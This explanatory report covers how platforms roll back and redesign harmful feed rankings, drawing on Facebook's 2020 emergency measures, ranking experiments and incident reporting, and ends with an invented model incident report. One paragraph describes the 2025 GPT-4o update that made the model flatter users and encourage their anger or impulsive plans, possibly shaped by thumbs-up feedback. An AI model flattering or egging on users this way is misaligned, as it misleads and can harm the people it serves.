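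A partial response is justified at a lower probability of harm than a full rollback. Suppose a full rollback sacrifices 1 unit of benefit a day if the alarm is false and prevents 4 units of harm a day if it is right, while switching off one signal sacrifices a quarter as much benefit and prevents three-quarters as much harm. The company should then switch off the signal once the probability that the alarm is right exceeds 0.25 / (0.25 + 3), or about 8%. A full rollback would prevent 1 more unit of harm but sacrifice another 0.75 units of benefit, so it is the better choice only when that probability exceeds 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or about 43%.

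Some harm persists after a rollback. For example, switching X's algorithm off did not reverse the effects of switching it on. If each day of delay also causes lasting harm L, H + L replaces H in the formula. With C at 1, H at 4 and L at 5, the threshold drops from 20% to 10%.

A test result due soon can justify waiting, but only if switching back and forth has a cost of its own, such as engineering work, new faults or confusion among publishers. Call the one-off cost of an unnecessary round trip S, and let the result be due in d days. The company should roll back now if

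p > (Cd + S) / (Cd + S + Hd)

With C at 1, H at 4 and S at 6, the threshold is 50% if the result is due in two days and 23% if it is due in 30. Adding the lasting harm of 5 a day lowers the two-day threshold to 31%. If S is zero, the original formula applies, and the coming result is no reason to wait. The company can usually finish the test after a rollback by keeping a small random group on the new version, unless the suspected harm is too serious to expose anyone to it.

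### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

The exact timing and effects of most of Facebook's 63 "break-glass" measures are still secret, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out. The public has descriptions of 12, from a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Jackson was one of the memo's writers. These seven give an idea of the range:

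| Measure | First switched on | Lifted | Restored | Lifted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demote likely hate speech and incitement in proportion to the classifier's confidence | 20–29 October | 3 December | After the attack | 25 January |
| Freeze comments in groups with many hateful or violent ones | October | 1 December | After the attack | 29 January |
| Demote posts with keywords alleging voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for new false claims | 30 January |
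| Demote people who repeatedly posted misinformation | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
| Demote low-quality news and promote high-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |
| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Kept | | |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | October | Kept | | |

Facebook had lifted eight of the 12 measures by 10 December. It restored seven of them in the days after the attack and had lifted all seven again by early April. It kept the other four of the 12, one of them in a weaker form.

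Proportional demotion, the first measure in the table, was among the most effective, according to internal messages. If a classifier rated a post 30% likely to be hate speech, Facebook demoted it by 30%. This let Facebook use predictions that were far too unreliable to justify removing a post. One employee estimated that at 95% precision, meaning that 95% of flagged posts were hate speech, Facebook's automated systems caught only about 1% of the hate speech on the platform. To catch even 10%, their precision would have had to drop below 25%.

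On a platform with 10,000 hateful posts, the strict setting would catch 100 of them, along with about five harmless posts. The looser setting would catch 1,000 hateful posts and more than 3,000 harmless ones. Deleting everything the looser setting catches would be hard to justify, but a modest demotion harms each author much less. Demotion may also limit spread less than its percentage suggests, since in the simulation described earlier, a 10% reduction in visibility hardly changed how far a post spread.

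Other measures slowed the growth of groups. Facebook limited each member to 100 invitations a day and, after the election, to 30. An internal assessment in early 2021 found that lower limits reduced the number of people joining groups by 3–5% and the number of groups active each day by 1–2%. It found no significant effect on the outcomes Facebook cared about most, though staff had anecdotal evidence that the limits slowed problematic groups. Few emergency measures have such a clear estimate of their downside, C in the decision rule. The benefit was much harder to measure, partly because a few fast-growing groups barely change an average over all groups.

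Facebook began lifting the measures when its indicators of violent incitement had returned to their pre-election levels. But the measures affected those indicators. If the measures were hiding 40% of violent posts, a reading of 10 per 10,000 views would have been about 17 without them. Facebook could have checked by lifting each measure for a small random group of users and monitoring their feeds. Instead, the election calendar seems to have influenced the company more than any such test. It rejected a senator's request to keep the measures through Georgia's Senate runoff on 5 January because it reserved them for national events.

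On 8 December, a Facebook employee noticed that staff had switched off three measures too early by mistake, including the freeze on comments in hateful groups. The company left them off, partly because outsiders were unlikely to notice.

The number of measures that Facebook lifted is uncertain. The congressional investigators counted at least 34, while The Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* cites an internal spreadsheet showing up to 22. The whistleblower Frances Haugen accused the company of lifting them "to prioritize growth over safety". Fortune (2021) reported that critics also complained that Facebook did not use its most powerful measures until the violence had begun. Writing for Just Security, members of the committee's staff credited Facebook with using many of the measures effectively before the election, but faulted it for not acting decisively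 against "Stop the Steal", the movement to overturn the result.

Rosen argued that the measures responded to specific signals, such as a surge in reported posts, and that Facebook withdrew them gradually as those signals faded. Many stayed in place through the inauguration on 20 January. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on the handling of one part of a much larger effort, and said responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them.

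The dates partly support this. Facebook reduced the news-quality measure to 75%, 50% and 25% strength over ten days before ending it. But it halved proportional demotion one day and ended it the next, less than four weeks after news organizations called the election for Joe Biden.

Nobody knows whether keeping all the measures would have changed what happened at the Capitol. The first Stop the Steal group gained more than 360,000 members in under a day in early November, after Facebook had stopped recommending new and political groups. Members could still invite people, and 0.3% of the members of such groups sent 30% of the invitations. This suggests the emergency measures were too weak to contain the movement even while they were on. Lifting them may still have done harm, because the movement could have grown even faster without them. Facebook's own later analysis found that staff had concentrated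 on individual violations and overlooked how the groups worked together.

### The promise to stop recommending political groups

One of the measures that Facebook kept, a halt to recommending political groups, was not fully working. The company told Congress in October 2020 that it had stopped these recommendations, and it repeated the claim in blog posts on 6 and 11 January 2021, The Markup (2021) reported. The Markup's Citizen Browser project was collecting the feeds of a paid panel of Facebook users across the country. On 19 January, The Markup revealed that 12 of the 100 groups recommended most often to about 1,900 panelists in December were political. Members of some of these groups had called for violence against lawmakers.

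Facebook's staff started looking for the fault the same day. The Markup reconstructed what had gone wrong from their work logs, which were among the documents that Haugen later disclosed. Facebook updated its list of political groups in real time, but the recommender relied on caches, temporary copies stored on servers and users' devices. Some were refreshed only every 24 to 48 hours, so Facebook could go on recommending a group for up to two days after listing it as political.

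The list itself caused more trouble because Facebook classified a group as political by looking only at the past seven days of posts. A candidate's fan club could argue about the election for months, post only birthday greetings for a week, and become eligible for recommendation again. The list had a turnover of only 12%, but groups moving on and off it accounted for almost 90% of the impressions (times users saw a recommendation for a political group) that Facebook counted while investigating.

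Some errors would have been easy to catch. More than 19% of panelists who had voted for Donald Trump were recommended a group called "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024", which could have been classified by its name alone. Keeping each group on the list for, say, three months after its last political week would have reduced the turnover, but it would also have excluded groups that are political only occasionally. Many neighbourhood groups started discussing politics during the protests after George Floyd's murder, and they would have remained ineligible long after they went back to discussing lost pets and road closures.

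On 25 January, a Facebook employee declared the problem "mitigated", although the investigation into its causes was still under way. Recommendations of political groups to the panel virtually stopped on 29 January, three days after Senator Ed Markey wrote to demand an explanation. Facebook blamed "technical issues" in its reply.

Stopping the recommendations probably slowed the groups' growth. A fan club for Trump's press secretary Kayleigh McEnany went from about 440 new members a day to 300, according to The Markup's *Facebook Says "Technical Issues" Were the Cause of Broken Promise to Congress* (2021). However, Trump and McEnany left office on 20 January, which would have reduced interest in the group anyway. Its continued growth shows that people also found it in other ways.

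By June, Facebook was recommending political groups again. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) reports that just under a third of 2,315 panelists received at least one such recommendation between February and June. Facebook replied that even if every example were a mistake, they would make up only 0.2% of the groups recommended to the panel.

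Both figures can be right. The Markup counted more than 460,000 recommended groups, or about 200 for each panelist. If each of 200 recommendations has a 0.2% chance of being political, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.998^200 = 33%

Facebook measured how often its filter failed, while The Markup measured how many people were still recommended political groups. The filter had improved, since only one of the 100 most recommended groups was now political, compared with 12 in December. But Facebook had promised to stop these recommendations altogether, and the share of users who saw one is the better test of that promise. The Markup's panel was older, whiter and more liberal than the population, so the exact share might differ on Facebook as a whole, but such a panel can still show that a fix has not fully worked.

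### Checking that a rollback worked

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage their anger or impulsive plans. The update had done well in automated evaluations and a small A/B test, and OpenAI had released it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company finished the release on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. As with Facebook's 2018 ranking, part of the cause may have been a signal based on user feedback, in this case the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The fault was easier to verify and reverse than a bad ranking change, because anyone could see the flattery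 in a single conversation and restoring the old model restored the old behaviour. A bad ranking change may be visible only in averages over many feeds, and publishers can keep writing for the new ranking after the company has withdrawn it.

A company that rolls back a feed should therefore do more than confirm that it has changed a setting:

1. Record which ranking version, weights and filters produced a sample of real feeds on every app and website. Repeat the check after the slowest cache has refreshed.
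2. Count the hostile posts that users actually saw, and the share of users who saw at least one. A filter's own count of what it blocked does not include what it missed.
3. Compare users on the restored ranking with a small random group still on the new one, if it is safe to keep such a group. A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake a quieter week of news for success.
4. Report results separately for the countries and languages where the alarm sounded, using speakers of those languages to check the labels.
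5. Look at other routes to the same posts, such as notifications, search, group recommendations and invitations.
6. Check whether users still follow hostile accounts that they found through the new ranking, and whether the fixed panel of publishers is still posting more attacks than before the release.
7. Have people read a random sample of the posts and groups that any temporary demotion affected, and estimate how many were harmless. Restore their normal ranking and correct the classifier.
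8. Before lifting an emergency measure, switch it off for a small random group and see whether hostile posts increase. Write down who may lift it and on what evidence.
9. Ask someone outside the responsible team to repeat the main measurements after a week, a month and three months, preferably with data from an independent panel. Facebook's fix for political groups looked complete at the end of January and had failed again by June.

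## Changing what the feed is optimised for

A rollback restores the previous ranking, but on most platforms that ranking also maximised engagement. If the previous ranking already favoured hostile posts, the company has to change the ranking objective. The company can adjust one weight, drop a signal for certain topics, add users' judgements of what they see, reward posts that people on opposing sides value, or let users choose between feeds. Facebook has tried most of these, and outside researchers have tested several on real feeds.

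### Reweighting the angry reaction

In 2017 Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that this applied to all five new emojis, including "love" and "sad", so Facebook had not singled out anger. Merrill and Oremus report that the company cut the value of every reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it stopped counting the angry reaction and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

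Staff had proposed something similar in July 2019, because angry reactions were especially common on toxic posts. One employee thought the change would raise "fewer policy concerns" than trying to identify toxic comments. But executives would have had to accept that some emotions count for more than others, and Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute. Later research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, which gave the company a reason to act that didn't require judging anyone's politics.

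After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The published accounts don't include the size of these reductions. Activity held up because the change barely lowered most posts' scores, though it greatly lowered the scores of posts that drew mainly anger. People clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. At 1.5 points each, angry reactions had supplied about 640 million points a week, or 1% of what likes supplied.

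Reweighting fixes only the signal that someone has identified. In the earlier example, the provocation would still have outranked the family photo on comments alone. People had used single-character comments, such as a full stop, to push posts up the feed, each worth 15 likes, until Facebook stopped counting them. The company also tended to set very high weights on features it wanted people to adopt. The weight on live video could reach 600 times, which helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped it at 60 immediately after the attack on the Capitol.

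### Why halving a score can fail

Facebook could demote a suspect post by cutting its score in half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion.

Suppose ordinary posts score 300. Halving a suspect post's score from 500 to 250 moves it below them, but a post with a billion points still has 500 million after halving and stays at the top of the feed. Facebook would have to halve that score 22 times to get it below 300. The highest-scoring posts were presumably those the system predicted would draw the most comments and reshares, so the demotion failed for the posts most likely to spread.

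A company can cap scores before it applies the demotion, or move the post down a fixed number of places whatever its score. With a cap of 500, the billion-point post would fall to 250. In either case the company should check how many views demoted posts lose, because a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer views.

### Dropping a signal for some topics

Facebook's ranking system also predicted how many comments and shares a post would attract as it passed down a chain of reshares, and ranked posts with higher predictions higher. Staff called this "downstream MSI", after the 2018 "meaningful social interactions" measure. Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing its influence on civic and health posts limited the spread of false content in early tests, and that Facebook made this change in spring 2020. This appears to be the topic-specific rollback that Rosen dated to late 2019.

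In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, presented a plan to extend the change to other topics. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That condition was very hard to meet, and it was not a fair way to judge a new objective, because a change that prevented angry arguments would lower MSI, the existing objective, even if users were glad to be rid of them.

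After the attack on the Capitol, Facebook tried two methods of showing people less political content of any kind. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) announced the first tests in February 2021.

Facebook tried demoting sensitive topics wholesale. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs* summarizes internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained. In tests in the United States and Canada, engagement with traditional outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40–60%, while less trustworthy outlets gained. Users were less satisfied and donated less through Facebook's fundraising tool. Zuckerberg had ended the programme by the end of June 2022.

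The other method was to rank political posts by different signals. Facebook gave less weight to predicted comments and shares, and more to the chance that a user would give the post negative feedback. In surveys, users with this version reported seeing less content they didn't find valuable, and Facebook adopted it worldwide in July 2022. Political content eventually made up less than 3% of views, down from 6% around the 2020 election, according to Social Media Today.

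Estimates of the policy's effect range from almost nothing to a cut of more than 70%. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* found that the volume of political posts fell by only 0.4–0.6% after February 2021, with no significant change in their share of the feed. But Facebook was then testing the policy on only a small percentage of American users. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, followed Italian politicians' posts from 2021 to 2025. Average views per post for re-elected members of parliament fell by 72%, from about 53,000 to 15,000. The fall began in autumn 2021, about ten months before Facebook announced the worldwide change.

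Giglietto had no comparison group of non-political pages, so part of that drop could have other causes. Talaga and colleagues had one and found a fall of similar size in reactions to American news.

The policy also affected some political accounts much more than others. Giglietto tracked 146 Italian accounts from a list of extremist pages, most of them hostile to vaccines, mainstream media and public institutions. Their posts lost a modest share of their views, but the accounts posted more often, and their total weekly reach rose. An account whose posts each lose 10% of their views has to post only 11% more to keep the same total. By contrast, Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality American news outlets lost more reactions than other outlets under the policy and gained more once it ended. Meta's internal tests had suggested the opposite, perhaps because they covered a shorter period.

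Instagram had a similar policy. Fortune (2024) reported that five large political and advocacy accounts, including Hillary Clinton's, lost an estimated 65% of their average weekly reach per post over ten weeks in 2024. Five accounts are too few to establish an average effect. But they often posted about voting and reproductive rights, which illustrates the main drawback of demoting a whole topic, that it hides calm and useful posts along with hostile ones.

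Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around political content, according to Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*. Italian members of parliament regained about 65% of their earlier reach. Fifty large publishers got three times as much engagement on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025 as a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics company NewsWhip in Maher's *Facebook Engagement Jumps for Media, But Monetization Is Elusive (for now)*.

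### Adding users' own judgements

A platform can avoid having to decide which posts are political by asking a small sample of users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. A model learns to predict the answers, and its prediction becomes another term in the weighted sum. Meta said in April 2023 that it was moving towards signals based on what users called informative, worth their time or meaningful. Giglietto notes that Meta has not disclosed which of these signals it used for political posts.

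The holiday photo and the post mocking the other party's voters scored 0.098 and 0.223 under X's weights. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of viewers would call the photo worth their time, and that 30% would say so of the mocking post. If w is the weight of the new term, the photo takes the slot when

0.098 + 0.60w > 0.223 + 0.30w

or when w is above about 0.42. The company doesn't need to decide whether either post is political.

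Survey signals reflect what readers value, though, and some readers value attacks on their opponents. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what each reader wanted to see, the share of such attacks stayed about the same. Surveys of readers also don't measure a post's effect on the people it insults.

### Ranking for agreement across sides

Bridging-based ranking favours content valued by people on opposing sides. Community Notes, which lets X's users add corrections to posts, works on this principle, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments, according to Stray and colleagues. A simple version scores each post by the lower of two groups' ratings. Suppose Democrats give one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans give it 1, while both give a second post 3. Both posts average 3, but the second ranks higher because its lower rating is 3 rather than 1.

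A platform can use real reactions for this if it can infer which side each user is on. Outside researchers rarely have enough reactions, so they have mostly had language models judge the text of posts instead. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned a social-science measure of antidemocratic attitudes into a ranking score. Researchers then tried such scores on people's own feeds.

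### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked feeds on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which Science published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model counted how many of eight attitudes from earlier research each political post expressed, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four were classed as hostile.

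The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension left their feeds unchanged for three days and then altered some of them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of half, which raised their exposure by 23%.

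On the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-point thermometer than their comparison group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effects were similar for supporters of both parties. Anger and sadness, measured by questions inside the feed, also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but the final survey found no significant effect on emotions. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist on the team, told Stanford University (2025) that polarizing posts can capture people's attention by making them feel bad.

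Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The two experiments had almost equal effects, even though the first removed nearly ten posts in every 100 (hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed) and the second added only about two and a half. Adding hostile posts may have more effect per post than removing them, or the similarity may be due to chance. The study also can't show whether the effects would last, because it measured attitudes only once afterwards.

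Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their experiment was too small to rule out that demoting hostile posts reduces it. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in their comparison group, a 38% difference that any company would notice if it were real.

The method didn't require X's cooperation, so outsiders can repeat the test when the ranking changes. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, describes the method as a possible way for researchers to avoid depending on platforms.

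### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of five new ranking algorithms or to a comparison group that kept the platforms' own rankings. A browser extension applied the new algorithms to participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. A panel of academics chose three of the algorithms through a competition.

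In this table, a negative figure for polarization is an improvement, and a negative figure for experience means people reported worse experiences. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
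| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations about a party | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
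| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

All five estimates for polarization are in the same direction, but the combined result is fragile. Its P value is about 0.02, while a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the team named in advance would require 0.005. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 points, narrowed by 1.5 points, a change significant only at the 10% level. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues makes a real effect more likely. The team found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

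The differences between the rankers could easily be due to chance. Still, Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to bridging in the strict sense, had the smallest estimated effect. Promoting constructive posts had a statistically significant effect only when the ranker also demoted toxic ones. These results give little support for a platform relying on bridging alone.

The experience score came from asking people whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Two of the rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline in the score. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankers may have replaced posts that users valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. That can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also replaced posts with ones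 from accounts users didn't follow, and it caused no significant decline.

Participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three minutes on X through the extension. These changes therefore mean that time spent fell by nearly 7% on Facebook and rose by about 11% on X. Across all three platforms, it fell by about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

### Whether effects this small matter

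Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point change with two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. The comparison shows the size of the change, not that running the rankers for longer would cancel another two and a half years' growth. Users seem to adjust within about three months, so a six-month test probably captured most of the effect on a person whose feed changed while other people's stayed the same. Other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly single sessions, move thermometer scores by 5.4 points on average, but it is unclear how long their effects last or how they could be delivered to millions of people. A platform, by contrast, can apply a ranking change to everyone and leave it in place.

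For someone repairing a bad release, it is more useful to compare the repair's effect with the harm the release caused. If an ordinary change of weights causes harm of at most a few hundredths of a standard deviation, a repair with an effect of 0.03 standard deviations could plausibly offset it.

The effect might grow if a whole platform adopted the ranking. The extension covered only computers, where participants did at least 30% of their social media use. If the effect is proportional to use, which is a guess, covering phones as well would multiply it by at most 3.3, to about 0.09 standard deviations. Users' friends would also share fewer hostile posts, and parties and publishers would gain less from attacking people.

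The benefit of changing what a feed is optimised for could shrink as publishers and users respond. Publishers might learn to satisfy the new formula without becoming less divisive, and users who enjoy arguments might move to another service. Nobody has measured these effects.

### Judgement, error, anger and money

All of these rankers contain political judgements. The eight attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues used include biased evaluation of politicized facts, so someone has to decide which evaluations are biased. Diverse Approval asked a language model to imagine an average Republican and an average Democrat, which leaves out people who fit neither description and wouldn't work in a country with six parties. Using real reactions lets users make the judgement, but it lets each side keep posts it dislikes from ranking highly. Even a reasonable post defending an unpopular minority might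 never win approval from both sides. A company can't make these judgements neutral, but it can reduce the problem by publishing its criteria and having people with opposing views check samples of the results.

Language models and other classifiers also make mistakes. The one that identified political posts for Diverse Approval was right 89.3% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.73, a measure that ignores posts the classifier correctly left unflagged. These figures imply that, of every 100 posts, it correctly flagged about 14 as political and misclassified about 11. The team did not systematically validate the model that predicted what both parties would value. It dropped a classifier for "nuance" because this mostly picked out long comments, and those for profanity and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive posts.

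During Facebook's debate over the emoji, one employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that cause it may be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Such posts are safer if a company stops rewarding anger than if it penalizes it. With a weight of zero, a video of police beating a protester would be ranked on its other signals, whereas with a negative weight a flood of angry reactions would bury it. Piccardi and colleagues reduced the risk to legitimate anger in another way, by demoting only posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes, so a furious post about a minister's corruption would normally keep its place. They also deleted nothing, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team was wary of "censorship concerns".

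Publishers will try to game any new objective, as they did with one-character comments. If a classifier rewards compassionate language, a party can use that language in its attacks. Approval from real users on both sides is harder to fake, though a determined group could run accounts that pose as its opponents. The company should keep its measure of hostile posts separate from the classifier it ranks with, because otherwise hostile posts that the classifier misses will also be missing from the measure.

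The effect on engagement varies. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped counting angry reactions, and most of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested increased time on X. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, but a 7% loss of time on Facebook would matter to a company that sells attention to advertisers. If the company refuses to accept any loss of engagement, as Zuckerberg did with downstream MSI, it will rule out changes that users and the public might think well worth the loss.

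### Letting users choose

A platform can leave part of the decision to its users. Instagram and Threads now let users choose "less", "standard" or "more" political content, and Facebook has a similar setting. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* describes these controls as part of a policy to treat politics more like other subjects.

Such settings let people choose how much politics they see, but not how hostile it is. Someone who wants to follow an election without reading insults has no suitable option. A platform could offer one by using a ranker like those above only for users who ask for it. This would also weaken the criticism that the company is imposing its own idea of good debate.

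Letting users choose their feed is not enough, however. Most X users in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had kept the default feed, so the company's choice of default still determines what most people see. Choosing a calmer feed also does little to change what parties and publishers post for everyone else. The users most hostile to the other side may be the least likely to choose one.

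## Reporting the incident, auditing the system and giving researchers data

After a company restores or redesigns its feed, regulators, researchers and users still need to know what went wrong and whether the repair works. The company can publish an incident report, let an independent auditor test the system, or give researchers data to run their own checks. European Union law requires yearly audits and some access to data, but hardly any law requires a company to report a ranking failure when it happens.

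### The demotion failure of 2021–2022

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The ranking system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods, but was distributing them more widely. Views of these accounts' posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The bug had been in the code since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

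The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all feed views to potential risks. Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company had detected problems on five occasions, coinciding with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose the accounts in question normally supplied 1% of views, and each of the five episodes lasted two weeks. Their share would have risen to 1.3% during each episode but averaged 1.13% over the whole period of about 23 weeks. The "half of all views" presumably counts every view that the faulty ranking could have affected, few of which would have been of harmful posts. To judge between the descriptions, outsiders would need the number of additional views, which neither the published extracts nor Osborne's statement gave.

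Facebook classed the failure as a level-one "site event", or SEV. Only level zero is more serious, and it is reserved for emergencies such as a global outage. Staff use the severity level to decide how quickly to respond and whom to alert. The level is usually obvious in an outage because the service stops working. A feed with broken demotions loads normally and may even get more engagement, so a company needs other criteria for ranking such failures, such as how many people saw the posts, how dangerous the posts were, and whether the affected countries were close to an election or to violence.

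Each incident also needs one owner and a timeline that records separately when the fault entered the system, when it began to affect users, when staff noticed it, and when they stopped it. The fault in Facebook's system lay dormant for about two years, and staff then took about five months to stop it. Better testing might have shortened the first period, while shortening the second required better diagnosis or a temporary workaround.

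After the repair, the company should review why its existing checks didn't catch the fault and assign each improvement to someone, with a deadline. Facebook, for example, could have checked every day how many views demoted posts got compared with similar posts it hadn't demoted. A shrinking gap would have pointed directly to a problem with the demotions, whereas a surge of misinformation has many possible causes.

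Facebook's engineers circulated their review inside the company in March 2022, and the public learned of it only through a leak. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in such a complex system, but asked, "How would we even know?" Facebook officials had said they wanted to explain demotions better but feared that details would help people game the system. That is a good reason to keep a classifier's thresholds secret, but not to withhold the dates of a failure, the countries it affected and the number of additional views.

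### Why few laws require an incident report

The DSA relies on yearly assessments of systemic risk, which platforms publish after a delay. By December 2024 TikTok's auditor had reported on the company's 2024 risk assessment, but TikTok had published only the one for 2023, as Albert (2024) notes in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. The European Commission can see these documents earlier, but it keeps most of them confidential. In June 2024 it confirmed its refusal to release one platform's risk assessment, according to the European Ombudsman. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* reports that the Commission applies a general presumption of nondisclosure to the evidence it collects in DSA investigations.

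Platforms must promptly tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but a ranking fault is not normally a crime. The Commission and the board of national regulators have also been preparing a protocol for incidents and crises, which eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* says is meant to coordinate the response to major information manipulation. A company's own mistake in setting a ranking weight would not clearly qualify.

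The EU's AI Act imposes a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large platforms to the high-risk list, but the final law left them out. Even if the law had included them, many ranking failures would have fallen outside the duty, because a serious incident under the Act involves harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A 20% rise in hostile posts, for example, would be hard to fit into that definition.

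Voluntary databases fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit reports, has entries for both Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the later demotion failure. The entry for the 2018 change consists of the article by Hagey and Horwitz, and the other includes The Verge's report. Both articles relied on internal documents that Facebook had not published. The database is useful for finding known cases, but nobody can use it to estimate how often ranking systems fail or whether one company has more failures than another, because a company with more leaks or press attention will look worse.

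The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria include the kind of harm, who suffered it and what the system was doing. Regulators and the people who run incident databases could combine their records if they all used these criteria. But the framework doesn't require companies to report incidents, and its general categories would need additions for feeds, especially the baseline against which any amplification was measured.

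Information can also come from whistleblowers. Frances Haugen's documents are still the main source on the 2018 change, and the Commission has run a channel for anonymous tips about DSA breaches since 2024. But whistleblowers can disclose only what they have seen, usually after the harm has happened, and they take a considerable personal risk. Internal documents are also less informative if staff don't write down their concerns for fear of a leak. A company can reduce this problem by protecting employees who raise concerns and by requiring the incident owner to record disagreements about the cause or severity.

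### A model incident report

In this invented case, a platform finds that a new release has increased exposure to hostile posts in two countries, A and B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | The main feed showed more hostile posts in A and B after release 41 |
| Severity and owner | Level 1, where 0 is the worst. The owner is the head of feed safety, who doesn't report to the ranking team |
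| Change | Release 41 raised the reply weight from 5 to 8 for all users |
| Timeline | 2 March: release. 14 March: alarm. 17 March: a second sample confirms it. 19 March: engineers restore the old weight. 23 March: exposure is back to the holdout's level |
| People affected | 6.2 million daily users in A and B. Other countries showed no detectable change |
| Size and baseline | 12.1 hostile posts per 100, against 10.0 in a holdout of 62,000 people on release 40 (difference 2.1, 95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.2). About 177 million additional views before the rollback |
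| Cause | The reply weight, with high confidence. A random group with the old weight and the rest of release 41 saw 10.2 |
| Why tests missed it | The A/B test reported one worldwide average, and only 3% of its users were in A and B |
| Classifier errors | Local speakers agreed with 84% of "hostile" labels in A and 71% in B |
| Not known | Whether anyone became more hostile to the other side. The company ran no survey in A or B |
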